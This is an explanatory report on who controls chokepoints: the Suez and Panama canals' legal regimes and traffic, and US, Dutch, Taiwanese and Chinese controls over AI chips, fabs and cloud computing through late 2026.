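Egypt kept the canal closed to Israel after the 1957 declaration. Three weeks after Egypt issued it, a spokesman for Nasser announced that no Israeli ship would pass. According to COJS's *May 17, 1957 Suez Canal Crisis*, he relied on Article X of the 1888 Convention and on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Article X argument is weak because that article does not override the promise of free passage. The self-defence argument is stronger because the Charter came later and prevails over other treaties. But a country claiming self-defence has to show that it faces an armed attack, and in 1951 the Security Council had found that Egypt had no need to defend itself in this way. Egypt could also point out that Britain had excluded its own enemies from the canal in two world wars.

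No court ruled on the question. Egypt had agreed to take disputes to the International Court only with parties to the 1888 Convention, and Israel was not one. Britain, France or another signatory could have tried to bring a case, but none did.

In June 1967 Israel captured Sinai and reached the canal's eastern bank. Egypt closed the canal, trapping fifteen foreign merchant ships inside. The two armies shelled each other across the water until a ceasefire in August 1970, and they fought again in October 1973. Israeli forces pulled back from the canal in early 1974, but it stayed shut until 5 June 1975. For those eight years, trade between Europe and Asia went round Africa. Shipowners ordered much larger tankers to make the longer voyage profitable, and many of these were too big for the canal when it reopened. The 1888 treaty forbids fighting in the canal but provides no means of separating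 armies already there.

Israel finally gained its right of passage in the 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, which bases that right on the 1888 Convention. Since then the canal has closed only briefly, including for six days in March 2021, when the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground.

### An open canal with a dangerous approach

Since late 2023 the threat to traffic has come from Yemen, about 2,000 kilometres south of the canal. The Houthis, an armed group that controls much of the country, announced that November that they would attack Israeli ships in the Red Sea in response to the war in Gaza, and later widened their targets. Egypt kept the canal open, but ships using it to travel between Europe and Asia have to pass Yemen. The 1888 treaty bans fighting only in the canal, its ports and the water just outside them.

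Container lines began sending their ships round Africa in December 2023. According to an analysis by BIMCO, a shipowners' association, in MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026), the container ships using the canal in 2023 had an average combined capacity of 1.29 million standard twenty-foot containers (TEU) a week. From February 2024 to mid-2026 the average was 141,000 TEU, or 11 per cent of the 2023 level. Canal revenue fell from about $10.3 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024.

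Traffic has recovered quickly this year, partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Revenue in the second quarter was $1.26 billion, 13 per cent more than a year earlier (Diarra, 2026, *Suez Canal Revenue Climbs 13% as Tankers Return to the Red Sea*). In July it was up 42 per cent, which gCaptain's *Suez Canal Revival Gathers Pace as Hormuz Crisis Reroutes Ships* (2026) attributes to the closure and to Houthi threats in the southern Red Sea. That explanation is plausible for Saudi oil, which leaves from Yanbu and can go north through the canal without passing Yemen. The big container lines also began to return in July. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd moved one service back to Suez, and by mid-October carriers had announced changes to sixteen services.

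The latest monthly figures come from Xinhua's *Suez Canal revenues surge 105 pct to 780 mln USD in Nov* (2026).

| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 1,160 | 1,550 | +34% |
| Net tonnage | 48.4 million | 94.4 million | +95% |
| Average net tonnage per ship | 41,700 | 60,900 | +46% |
| Revenue | $380 million | $780 million | +105% |

Tonnage grew much faster than the number of ships because large vessels are coming back. *Suez Canal Revenue Still Far Below Peak, Egypt Says* (Ncube, 2026) reports that in October Egypt's prime minister put losses from the Red Sea attacks at more than $6 billion a year, with income still under half its peak. A full year at November's rate would bring in $9.4 billion, not far below the 2023 total.

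Container traffic has recovered less, and in the first half of October it was at 52 per cent of its level in the same weeks of 2023. Strategic Energy Map's *Suez Canal* (2026) reports that the canal now takes 36 per cent of the container capacity using either Suez or the Cape of Good Hope, compared with about 80 per cent before the attacks. Most northern European services still sail round Africa, and their owners say any further return depends on security in the Red Sea, which Egypt can't provide by keeping the canal open.

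## How did Panama gain its canal while the United States kept a guarantee?

Panama took over its canal on 31 December 1999, the date a treaty had set twenty-two years earlier. Under a second treaty, the United States retained a permanent right to help keep the canal open, and the two countries have never agreed on how far that right goes. Panama could not seize its canal in a single day, as Egypt had seized its canal company, because the United States held the land on both banks and had an army there.

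### Equal terms, except for American ships

The promise of equal access predates the canal. In 1850 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would control a canal across Central America alone. By 1900 the United States wanted to build one alone, and Britain consented in the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of 1901 in return for equal treatment. Article III, in the British foreign ministry's official text (FCDO, 1902), opened the canal to the merchant ships and warships of all nations observing its rules "on terms of entire equality". The negotiators took those rules largely from the 1888 Suez convention. In 1903 the newly independent Panama gave the United States control of the Canal Zone, a strip ten miles wide, for $10 million and $250,000 a year.

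In August 1912, two years before the canal opened, Congress exempted American ships sailing between American ports from tolls. President Taft signed the law and argued that "all nations" meant all other nations, so the country that had paid for the canal could favour its own ships. Supporters added that American law already reserved coastal trade for American ships, so no foreign shipowner would lose business.

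Britain replied that the exemption would shift the canal's costs onto everyone else. It would also affect foreign trade, because goods landed at an American port could go on by rail to Canada or Mexico. Britain had a good precedent in Canada, which had once refunded much of the Welland Canal toll for cargo that went on to Montreal and dropped the refund after the United States protested that it violated equal rights.

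Taft's government turned down Britain's request for arbitration. In March 1914 Woodrow Wilson, whose party had endorsed the exemption in the 1912 election, asked Congress to repeal it. He said that the exemption broke the treaty, and that without repeal he would not know how to deal with matters "of even greater delicacy". Historians usually take this to mean Mexico, where Wilson wanted British help against General Huerta's government. Congress repealed the exemption in June, two months before the canal opened, while insisting that it was giving up no rights. No court forced the United States to back down. Wilson thought Britain had the better legal case and he needed its goodwill elsewhere, and no shipowner yet depended on the exemption.

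### Two treaties, only one with an end date

Panamanians came to resent the Canal Zone, where American police and courts governed land in the middle of their country. About twenty Panamanians and four American soldiers died in January 1964 in riots over the right to fly Panama's flag there. After thirteen years of intermittent talks, President Jimmy Carter and Omar Torrijos, Panama's military ruler, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977.

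The Panama Canal Treaty abolished the Canal Zone in 1979 and left an American agency in charge of the canal until the end of 1999. Panama received a growing role in management and a share of the income. Country Studies, a Library of Congress handbook series, lists a fixed $10 million a year, up to $10 million more from any profits, and 30 cents for each net ton that passed through the canal. The tonnage payment alone was expected to bring in $40 million to $70 million a year.

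The neutrality treaty has no end date. Its rules are in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1977):

- **Access:** The canal must stay open in peace and war to ships of all nations, on the same "terms of entire equality" as in 1901.
- **Tolls:** Charges must be "just, reasonable, equitable and consistent with the principles of international law". The treaty sets no ceiling and, unlike Egypt's 1957 declaration, offers users no arbitration.
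- **Warships:** Every country's warships may cross, whatever their weapons, propulsion or destination, and Panama may not search them as a condition of passage.
- **Foreign troops:** After 1999 only Panama may operate the canal or keep military forces and bases on its territory.

American and Panamanian warships have a right to cross "expeditiously". The US Senate added that they may go to the head of the line in an emergency, and that the country operating the ship decides whether there is one. This written exception to equal treatment covers speed, not tolls. The treaty allows toll-free passage only for Colombia and Costa Rica.

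Other countries can promise to respect the canal's neutrality by joining a protocol. *Protocol to the Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists Egypt, which owns the Suez Canal, as a party from 1981 and Denmark, which once collected the Sound dues, from 1982.

### The DeConcini condition

Both treaties needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, where many members feared that Panama itself might stop traffic, perhaps through a strike or under a hostile government. Carter and Torrijos had already stated that each country could act against "any aggression or threat directed against the Canal", but that this gave the United States no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate wrote their statement into Article IV.

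Dennis DeConcini, a first-term Democrat from Arizona, wanted a stronger guarantee. If the canal is closed "or its operations are interfered with", his condition lets each country independently take the steps it considers necessary, "including the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". This applies even if there is no foreign aggressor. The condition also overrides "any other provision of the Treaty", which on a literal reading includes the promise not to intervene. The Senate accepted the condition and approved the neutrality treaty on 16 March 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than the treaty needed.

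The condition caused an outcry in Panama and nearly caused the second treaty to fail. In April, Senate leaders repaired some of the damage by adding a reservation to that treaty. It limits any American action under either treaty or the Senate's own conditions to keeping the canal "open, neutral, secure, and accessible", and it bars interpreting such action as a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. *Texts of the Panama Canal Treaties with United States Senate Modifications*, on CZBrats, a site for former Zone residents, reproduces the reservation.

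Panama answered in its own ratification, declaring that both countries remained bound by the UN Charter's ban on force and the non-intervention articles of the Organization of American States. It said that any measures to reopen the canal had to be consistent with "mutual respect and co-operation", and that it would reject any country's attempt to intervene in its affairs.

Supporters of the American reading can argue that Panama consented in advance by accepting the Senate's conditions when it ratified the treaty. Panama can reply that the UN Charter overrides other treaties and that a general consent given in 1978 cannot authorise an invasion decades later. The April reservation doesn't settle the matter because it limits the purpose of American action but not the means. Sending troops to end a strike that had stopped the locks would arguably fit its wording, and Panama would certainly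 call that intervention. The United States has the stronger textual case if someone has actually closed the canal. It has no textual support for taking the canal back, or for using force over a grievance that has not interrupted traffic.

The United States invaded Panama in December 1989, while it still ran the canal and had thousands of troops in the country. President George H. W. Bush gave four reasons for removing the military ruler, Manuel Noriega, and one was to protect the integrity of the canal treaties. The canal had been working normally until the invasion closed it for about a day. The UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 votes to 20.

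### How the Canal Authority rationed passage

Panama prepared for the handover by limiting politicians' control over the canal. Since 1994, its constitution has made the Panama Canal Authority an autonomous body with its own budget and staff. The president appoints ten of the eleven directors, including the minister who chairs the board, but most serve staggered nine-year terms, so a new president cannot replace them all at once. The Authority pays its surplus into the national treasury.

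Ships can reserve a crossing in advance for a fee or wait their turn. When requests exceed the available slots, the biggest customers generally get priority. The Authority has also auctioned some slots since 2006.

The canal could not meet demand for crossings during the drought of 2023 and 2024. Its locks lift ships up to Gatún Lake, a reservoir that also provides drinking water for about half the country, and each crossing sends roughly 190 million litres of fresh water out to sea. October 2023 was the driest October since records began in 1950. The Panama Canal Authority cut the number of daily crossings in steps and restored them as the rain returned.

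| From | Crossings a day |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions | About 36 |
| 30 July 2023 | 32 |
| 3 November 2023 | 25 |
| 1 December 2023 | 22 |
| 16 January 2024 | 24 |
| 25 March 2024 | 27 |
| 1 June 2024 | 32 |
| 1 September 2024 | 36 |

The Panama Canal Authority had planned to reduce daily transits to 18 in February 2024 but cancelled the cut after more rain fell than it expected. It also reduced the maximum draft, the depth to which a ship may sit in the water, from 50 feet to 44 in the larger locks, so big container ships had to carry less. More than 160 ships were waiting at one point in August 2023. That November, the Japanese company Eneos paid $3.975 million at auction for one transit slot, on top of the normal toll.

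In the fiscal year to September 2024, large ships made 9,944 crossings, 21 per cent fewer than the year before. The Authority's revenue still rose slightly, to about $4.99 billion, because the remaining places sold for more. An auction is neutral between flags, which is all the treaty requires, but it favours valuable cargo. Gas companies and container lines could afford to bid, while many ships carrying grain took longer routes. The owner of a scarce passage can therefore treat every nation equally and still make money from the shortage, which gives users a reason to want a rule on prices as well as on discrimination.

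Low rainfall has returned in 2026. Balboa News' *Mulino Reaffirms Panama Canal Neutrality in London* (2026) reports that the draft limit in the larger locks will fall from 50 feet to 49 on 27 December. According to Ruíz's *Canal de Panamá aclara que no reducirá los tránsitos*, incoming administrator Ilya Espino de Marotta ruled out reducing the number of crossings.

### The American claims since 2025

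In his inaugural address on 20 January 2025, President Trump said that "China is operating the Panama Canal", that Panama was overcharging American ships, and that "we're taking it back". The first claim was wrong, since the Canal Authority runs the locks and decides which ships cross. But a subsidiary of CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had run the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal, at either end of the canal, since 1997. American officials worried that China could use the ports to watch traffic or obstruct it in a war. A port operator does learn a lot about passing cargo, but it has no say over which ships cross.

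The complaint about fees was weaker. Tolls depend on a ship's type and size, not its flag. The Authority said American warships had paid $25.4 million over 26 years, or less than $1 million a year. American businesses bear much of the cost of the tolls, but only because most of the canal's cargo is going to or from the United States.

On 5 February 2025 the US State Department announced that American government ships would now cross the canal free of charge, and the Panama Canal Authority denied it the same day. Two months later the two governments agreed to look for a way to compensate the US Navy for its tolls. Britain objected to this idea in 1912, arguing that refunding a toll was no different in principle from not charging it. The neutrality treaty supports that objection, since it lists the countries that may have free passage and leaves out the United States. Marotta confirmed that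 American warships still pay.

The ban on foreign troops has proved more flexible. In April 2025 Panama agreed to let American forces train and rotate through Panamanian bases, but insisted that these were not American bases. The 1978 ratification papers, at the Senate's request, allowed for agreements to station American troops after 1999, so Panama can waive the ban for the United States without amending the treaty. In August 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, praised the jungle training in that year's multinational Panamax exercise, according to Crítica's *Hegseth* (2026).

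### What happened to the ports

To get out of the quarrel, CK Hutchison agreed in principle in March 2025 to sell most of its ports worldwide, including the two in Panama, to a group led by the American investment firm BlackRock and the shipping line MSC. China objected and the deal stalled. In late January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court declared the company's concessions unconstitutional. In February the government took over the ports and brought in Maersk's terminal company at Balboa and MSC's at Cristóbal as temporary operators.

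CK Hutchison was already in arbitration over its concession contract when it began a second case in August under an investment treaty, seeking more than $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026). The change of operators has also hurt the ports. Newsroom Panama's *The Rise of Some Terminals in Panama Compensates for the Decline* (2026) reports that container traffic in the first half of the year fell 11.9 per cent at Balboa and 34.9 per cent at Cristóbal, although gains at other terminals more than made up for it.

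Panama also complained that China had tightened checks on Panamanian-flagged ships after the ruling. In July the two governments still agreed to renew a treaty that gives those ships advantages in Chinese ports, according to AFP's *Panamá anuncia acuerdo marítimo con China pese a crisis por puertos* (2026).

The long-term future of the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal is unsettled. The Canal Authority does not want to take over existing concessions for now and plans two new terminals costing $2.6 billion instead, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *El Canal proyecta dos nuevos puertos y descarta, por ahora, asumir otros* (2026).

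The argument over who controls the canal has continued. On 10 November 2026, Hegseth said that Panama had pushed China aside and the United States now controlled the canal together with Panama (La Estrella de Panamá's *Hegseth afirma que Estados Unidos y Panamá ‘controlan juntos’ el Canal* (2026)). Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, replied that no other country controlled the canal's administration and that security cooperation did not change this (Newsroom Panama's *'The Panama Canal belongs exclusively to Panamanians' in Response to Hegseth's Comments* (2026)). President José Raúl Mulino repeated the commitment to neutrality in London on 1 December.

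### Whom has the neutrality treaty restrained?

The treaty has required little of Panama that it would not have done anyway, since the Canal Authority earns money from ships of every country. It has been more useful to Panama as a reason to refuse special treatment. When the United States demanded free passage, Panama, which has no army, refused and could say that granting it would be unfair to every other country.

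It is harder to show that the treaty has restrained the United States. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out force, but American troops have not seized the canal. The treaty may have helped, because the DeConcini condition offered no excuse for force while the canal was open. But Washington got much of what it wanted by other means. Panama left the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, soon after the US secretary of state visited in February 2025. The organisers of a State Department award later credited the American ambassador with that departure and with CK Hutchison's exclusion, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Embajador Kevin Cabrera recibe el premio Sue M. Cobb* (2026). The award is good evidence of what Washington wanted but poor evidence of what influenced Panama's judges. The treaty protects ships in transit, but it leaves port contracts and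 Panama's foreign policy open to pressure.

The treaty has no court or arbitrator, so Panama has tried to get more countries to join its neutrality protocol. Switzerland joined in July 2026 and Singapore in November, according to Newsroom Panama's *Singapore Joins Panama Canal Neutrality Treaty* (2026). *Desequilibrio diplomático* (2026), an opinion article in the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa, argues that relying on a single state as guarantor weakens the canal's neutrality. The new members do not solve that problem, because they promise only to respect neutrality and gain no right to defend it. Panama would have no other guarantor if the United States became the threat.

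## Who controls AI chips, fabs and cloud computing today, and on what terms?

The United States decides who may buy the most powerful AI chips, and no treaty limits what it may refuse. Its export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues the licences. The Netherlands, Taiwan and China each control something that chipmakers need, and cloud companies can cut off their own customers, but American rules have the widest reach.

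Under the "foreign direct product" rule, American export controls cover a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American software or equipment, as every advanced fab does. This lets Washington stop TSMC from selling chips it makes in Taiwan.

### From one country to three tiers

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The aim, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to limit exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. NVIDIA responded with new models for China that had slower connections between chips and so fell just outside the limits.

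BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by rating the processor itself. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An NVIDIA H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. NVIDIA also advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes the chip can skip zeros, which BIS does not count. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives the new limit as 4,800, or 1,600 for chips that pack enough performance into a small area. The H100's rating is more than three times the higher limit.

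In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control to more chipmaking equipment produced abroad. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

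- **Allies:** The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips without a cap.
- **Most other countries:** Each could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count, and approved data-centre operators could go beyond the cap if they met security conditions.
- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau:** These stayed closed.

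The AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and even some European Union members, such as Poland. Industry and several of these governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (Jenner & Block, *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*) and promised a simpler one. It took eighteen months to repeal the old rule formally.

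### Renting a chip instead of buying one

While the Commerce Department worked on a replacement, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 without a licence could still legally rent one in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

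BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that gap by placing a condition on chip sales, without declaring rental an export. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

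Commerce's new control on AI chip sales depends on who the customer is, so it applies to a data centre in Norway as much as to one in Malaysia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule as limiting sales to data centres in the embargoed countries, but older rules already covered those. The new control also applies after the sale, so an operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. BIS decides applications case by case.

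Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. The rule is already in force, but the public may comment on it until 19 January. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could be large. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs enormous recommender systems and also trains language models, and the data centre's operator would have to know which of the two ByteDance was using the chips for.

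The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order changed the government's term. The definition of a controlled chip does not depend on which term is used.

### What 12 million TPP buys

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the threshold for significant computing power at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Because the threshold measures performance rather than the number of chips, fewer of the newer chips fit under it.

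| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips that reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

NVIDIA usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so the limit of 760 H100s is about 95 servers. If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took ten times as many. So the limit is well below what a leading developer needs to train its largest models, but a company that only wants to run a model for a modest number of users can stay under it.

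The obvious way around the limit is to rent from several places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. Renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would therefore seem to stay legal. Training one model across them might be possible, but it would be slow and awkward. The firm calls the threshold and how BIS adds up sites key issues for companies to raise in their comments on the rule.

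### Who may buy

After the November rule, the result of the first test depends on where the buyer and its parent company are located and who the buyer's customers are.

| Buyer | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies in countries on none of BIS's lists, such as Japan or Germany | No licence |
| Buyers in countries that BIS lists for national-security, missile or arms-embargo reasons | Licence |
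| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Buyers in China | Licence; case by case for chips of about the H200's power, normally refused above that |
| Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere | Licence |
| Data centres anywhere that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence, case by case |

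BIS added the five countries in the third row because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or use that the licence forbids. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in its licensing system, so a government can lose access to chips because of what companies on its territory do.

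Under the exception for American-headquartered buyers, Amazon or Microsoft can expand in Malaysia once the required reports are filed, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. BIS can supervise American companies more easily, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently, but the exception is still a preference by nationality, like the one Britain objected to when Congress exempted American ships from Panama Canal tolls. The exception does not cover renting out computing power, so an American cloud company also needs a licence to supply a large Chinese customer from Malaysia.

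### Licences with a price

In August 2025 NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. NVIDIA's chip was the H20, a weakened model designed to comply with the 2023 export limits. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell China the much stronger H200 and raised the government's share to 25 per cent.

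The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can collect money on H200 sales to China through an import tariff. In January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not meant for use there. The H200 comes from Taiwan, and BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, so they are subject to the tariff when they enter the country. On a chip that costs $30,000, the government would take $7,500.

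The licensing terms came out the same week. BIS (2026) moved chips rated below 21,000 TPP, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example, is just under the first number. The law firm Pillsbury lists further conditions:

- The testing laboratory cannot be under the control of a company from China or another embargoed country.
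- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must secure the chips physically and screen its customers, so that nobody unauthorised can use them remotely.

The volume cap loosely gives American buyers priority, since a seller can increase its Chinese sales only after increasing its American ones. The terms don't limit what Washington may charge. A canal owner provides locks and dredging in return for its tolls, whereas the US government provides the buyer of an H200 with no service beyond permission.

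Beijing can also block chip imports. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and customs officers reportedly held up H200s when export licences first became available. A chip therefore needs the approval of two governments to reach a Chinese data centre legally.

### Promises to allies

The United States has not given any ally a binding guarantee of access to AI chips. The 18 countries in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but they had only an exemption in an American regulation, which ended with the rest of the rule. They now buy freely only because BIS does not currently require a licence for sales to them.

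The Trump administration has preferred deals with individual countries. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and reports at the time put the chip supply at up to 500,000 a year. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. Washington then approved chips in much smaller batches, beginning with licences that autumn for up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's newest processors for the Emirati company G42. On 10 July 2026 BIS announced that the Commerce Department had eased export controls for the Emirates.

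Officials considered turning this bargain into a general rule. A draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026. According to Reuters, officials considered making exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on the buyer's country investing in American data centres or giving security guarantees. The administration withdrew the draft, probably because officials disagreed about it. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two parallel policies, one tightening review of large chip orders and the other promoting American technology abroad. In March the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres and software for export.

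Singapore's experience shows that a friendly relationship guarantees little. It signed the State Department's Pax Silica declaration on secure technology supply chains in December 2025. Eleven months later, BIS put Singapore on the list of countries that need a licence.

### The Dutch, Taiwanese and Chinese gatekeepers

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. In 2023 it began requiring licences for the better models of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light, and in 2024 it took over from Washington the licensing of two older models. China can still buy many simpler machines and has been one of ASML's largest markets. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that one Senate bill would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

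Taiwan requires a permit for exports to listed companies, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list. It also requires its chipmakers to keep their newest processes at home. In September 2025 it tried to use chips as leverage in a diplomatic dispute unrelated to them. South Africa, a small customer, had downgraded Taiwan's office in Pretoria and told it to move. Taiwan announced restrictions on chip sales to South Africa and suspended them within days.

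TSMC also has to enforce American export controls on its customers. In 2024 investigators found processors made by TSMC inside Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei had been on an American blacklist for years. Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered them. Citing government officials, Allen (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors.

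BIS reacted by telling fabs and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip until shown otherwise. When BIS (2026) restated the system in April, there were three ways to overcome this presumption, which relied on approved chip designers, approved packaging companies, or designers that met set criteria. The November rule removes some of these options for designers based in, or owned from, countries that need a licence for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore now finds it harder to get a processor made in Taiwan, even one that has nothing to do with AI.

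China's power comes from refining most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside chipmaking machines and many other products. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. On 9 October it announced much wider rules, modelled on the American ones, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing would have reviewed case by case any use of the material in making advanced chips or in AI with possible military uses.

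Those rules never took full effect. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes how China suspended the October restrictions after Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in South Korea. In exchange, Washington suspended a rule extending its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China also promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers. These licences leave the licensing system intact, and Beijing can let them lapse. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* therefore overstates the change when it says they effectively remove certain controls in place since 2023.

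BIS has extended the American suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary on a site that tracks US regulations. ABC News still called the truce fragile in mid-November. Two months is a short time for a manufacturer planning its purchases, but the extension suggests that neither side wants to test the other's hold on supply right now.

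### When a cloud company cuts off a customer

A cloud company can cut off a customer without any change in the law, and much faster than a government can stop a shipment. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India had imposed no sanctions, and Nayara had paid for the software it was using. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

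Two months later, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service against an Israeli military intelligence unit. It disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people approved of the decision, but it still rested on one company's judgement.

Neither case concerned the large chip clusters that AI developers rent, but the legal position is much the same. A laboratory that rents computing power can rely on its contract only as long as the provider and the provider's government are willing to let it continue. Nayara got its services back quickly because Microsoft does business in India and an Indian court could hear the complaint.

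### How many chips get past the controls

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China, and published estimates span a wide range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These figures are based on public evidence, such as press reports of sellers and deals, so they miss smugglers who avoid publicity and may count others twice.

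The largest investigation in 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News gives the official chronology:

- The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025.
- In June 2025 NVIDIA stopped selling to it, and American agents and Singapore police inspected its sites.
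- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through the country to Malaysia.

CyberScoop reports $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reports more than $7 billion in NVIDIA sales to China linked to Alice Huang, who used to lead Megaspeed. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $7 billion would pay for 175,000 to 230,000 chips, more than Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The comparison is rough because the sum also covers servers and other equipment, and may cover several years. Some of the chips may have stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers remotely, which did not require a licence the way shipping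 chips to China did. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about whether such earlier arrangements were lawful.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his ties to Alice Huang, to whom he is not known to be related, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

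A second case shows how a buyer can defeat an inspection. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the group sent many of the servers on to China and set out thousands of dummies for auditors to count. If so, counting servers is weak verification, and an inspector would have to check that each machine is real and where it has been. One of the Senate bills would have the Commerce Department track the chips themselves.

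### Stopping passage, and who can object

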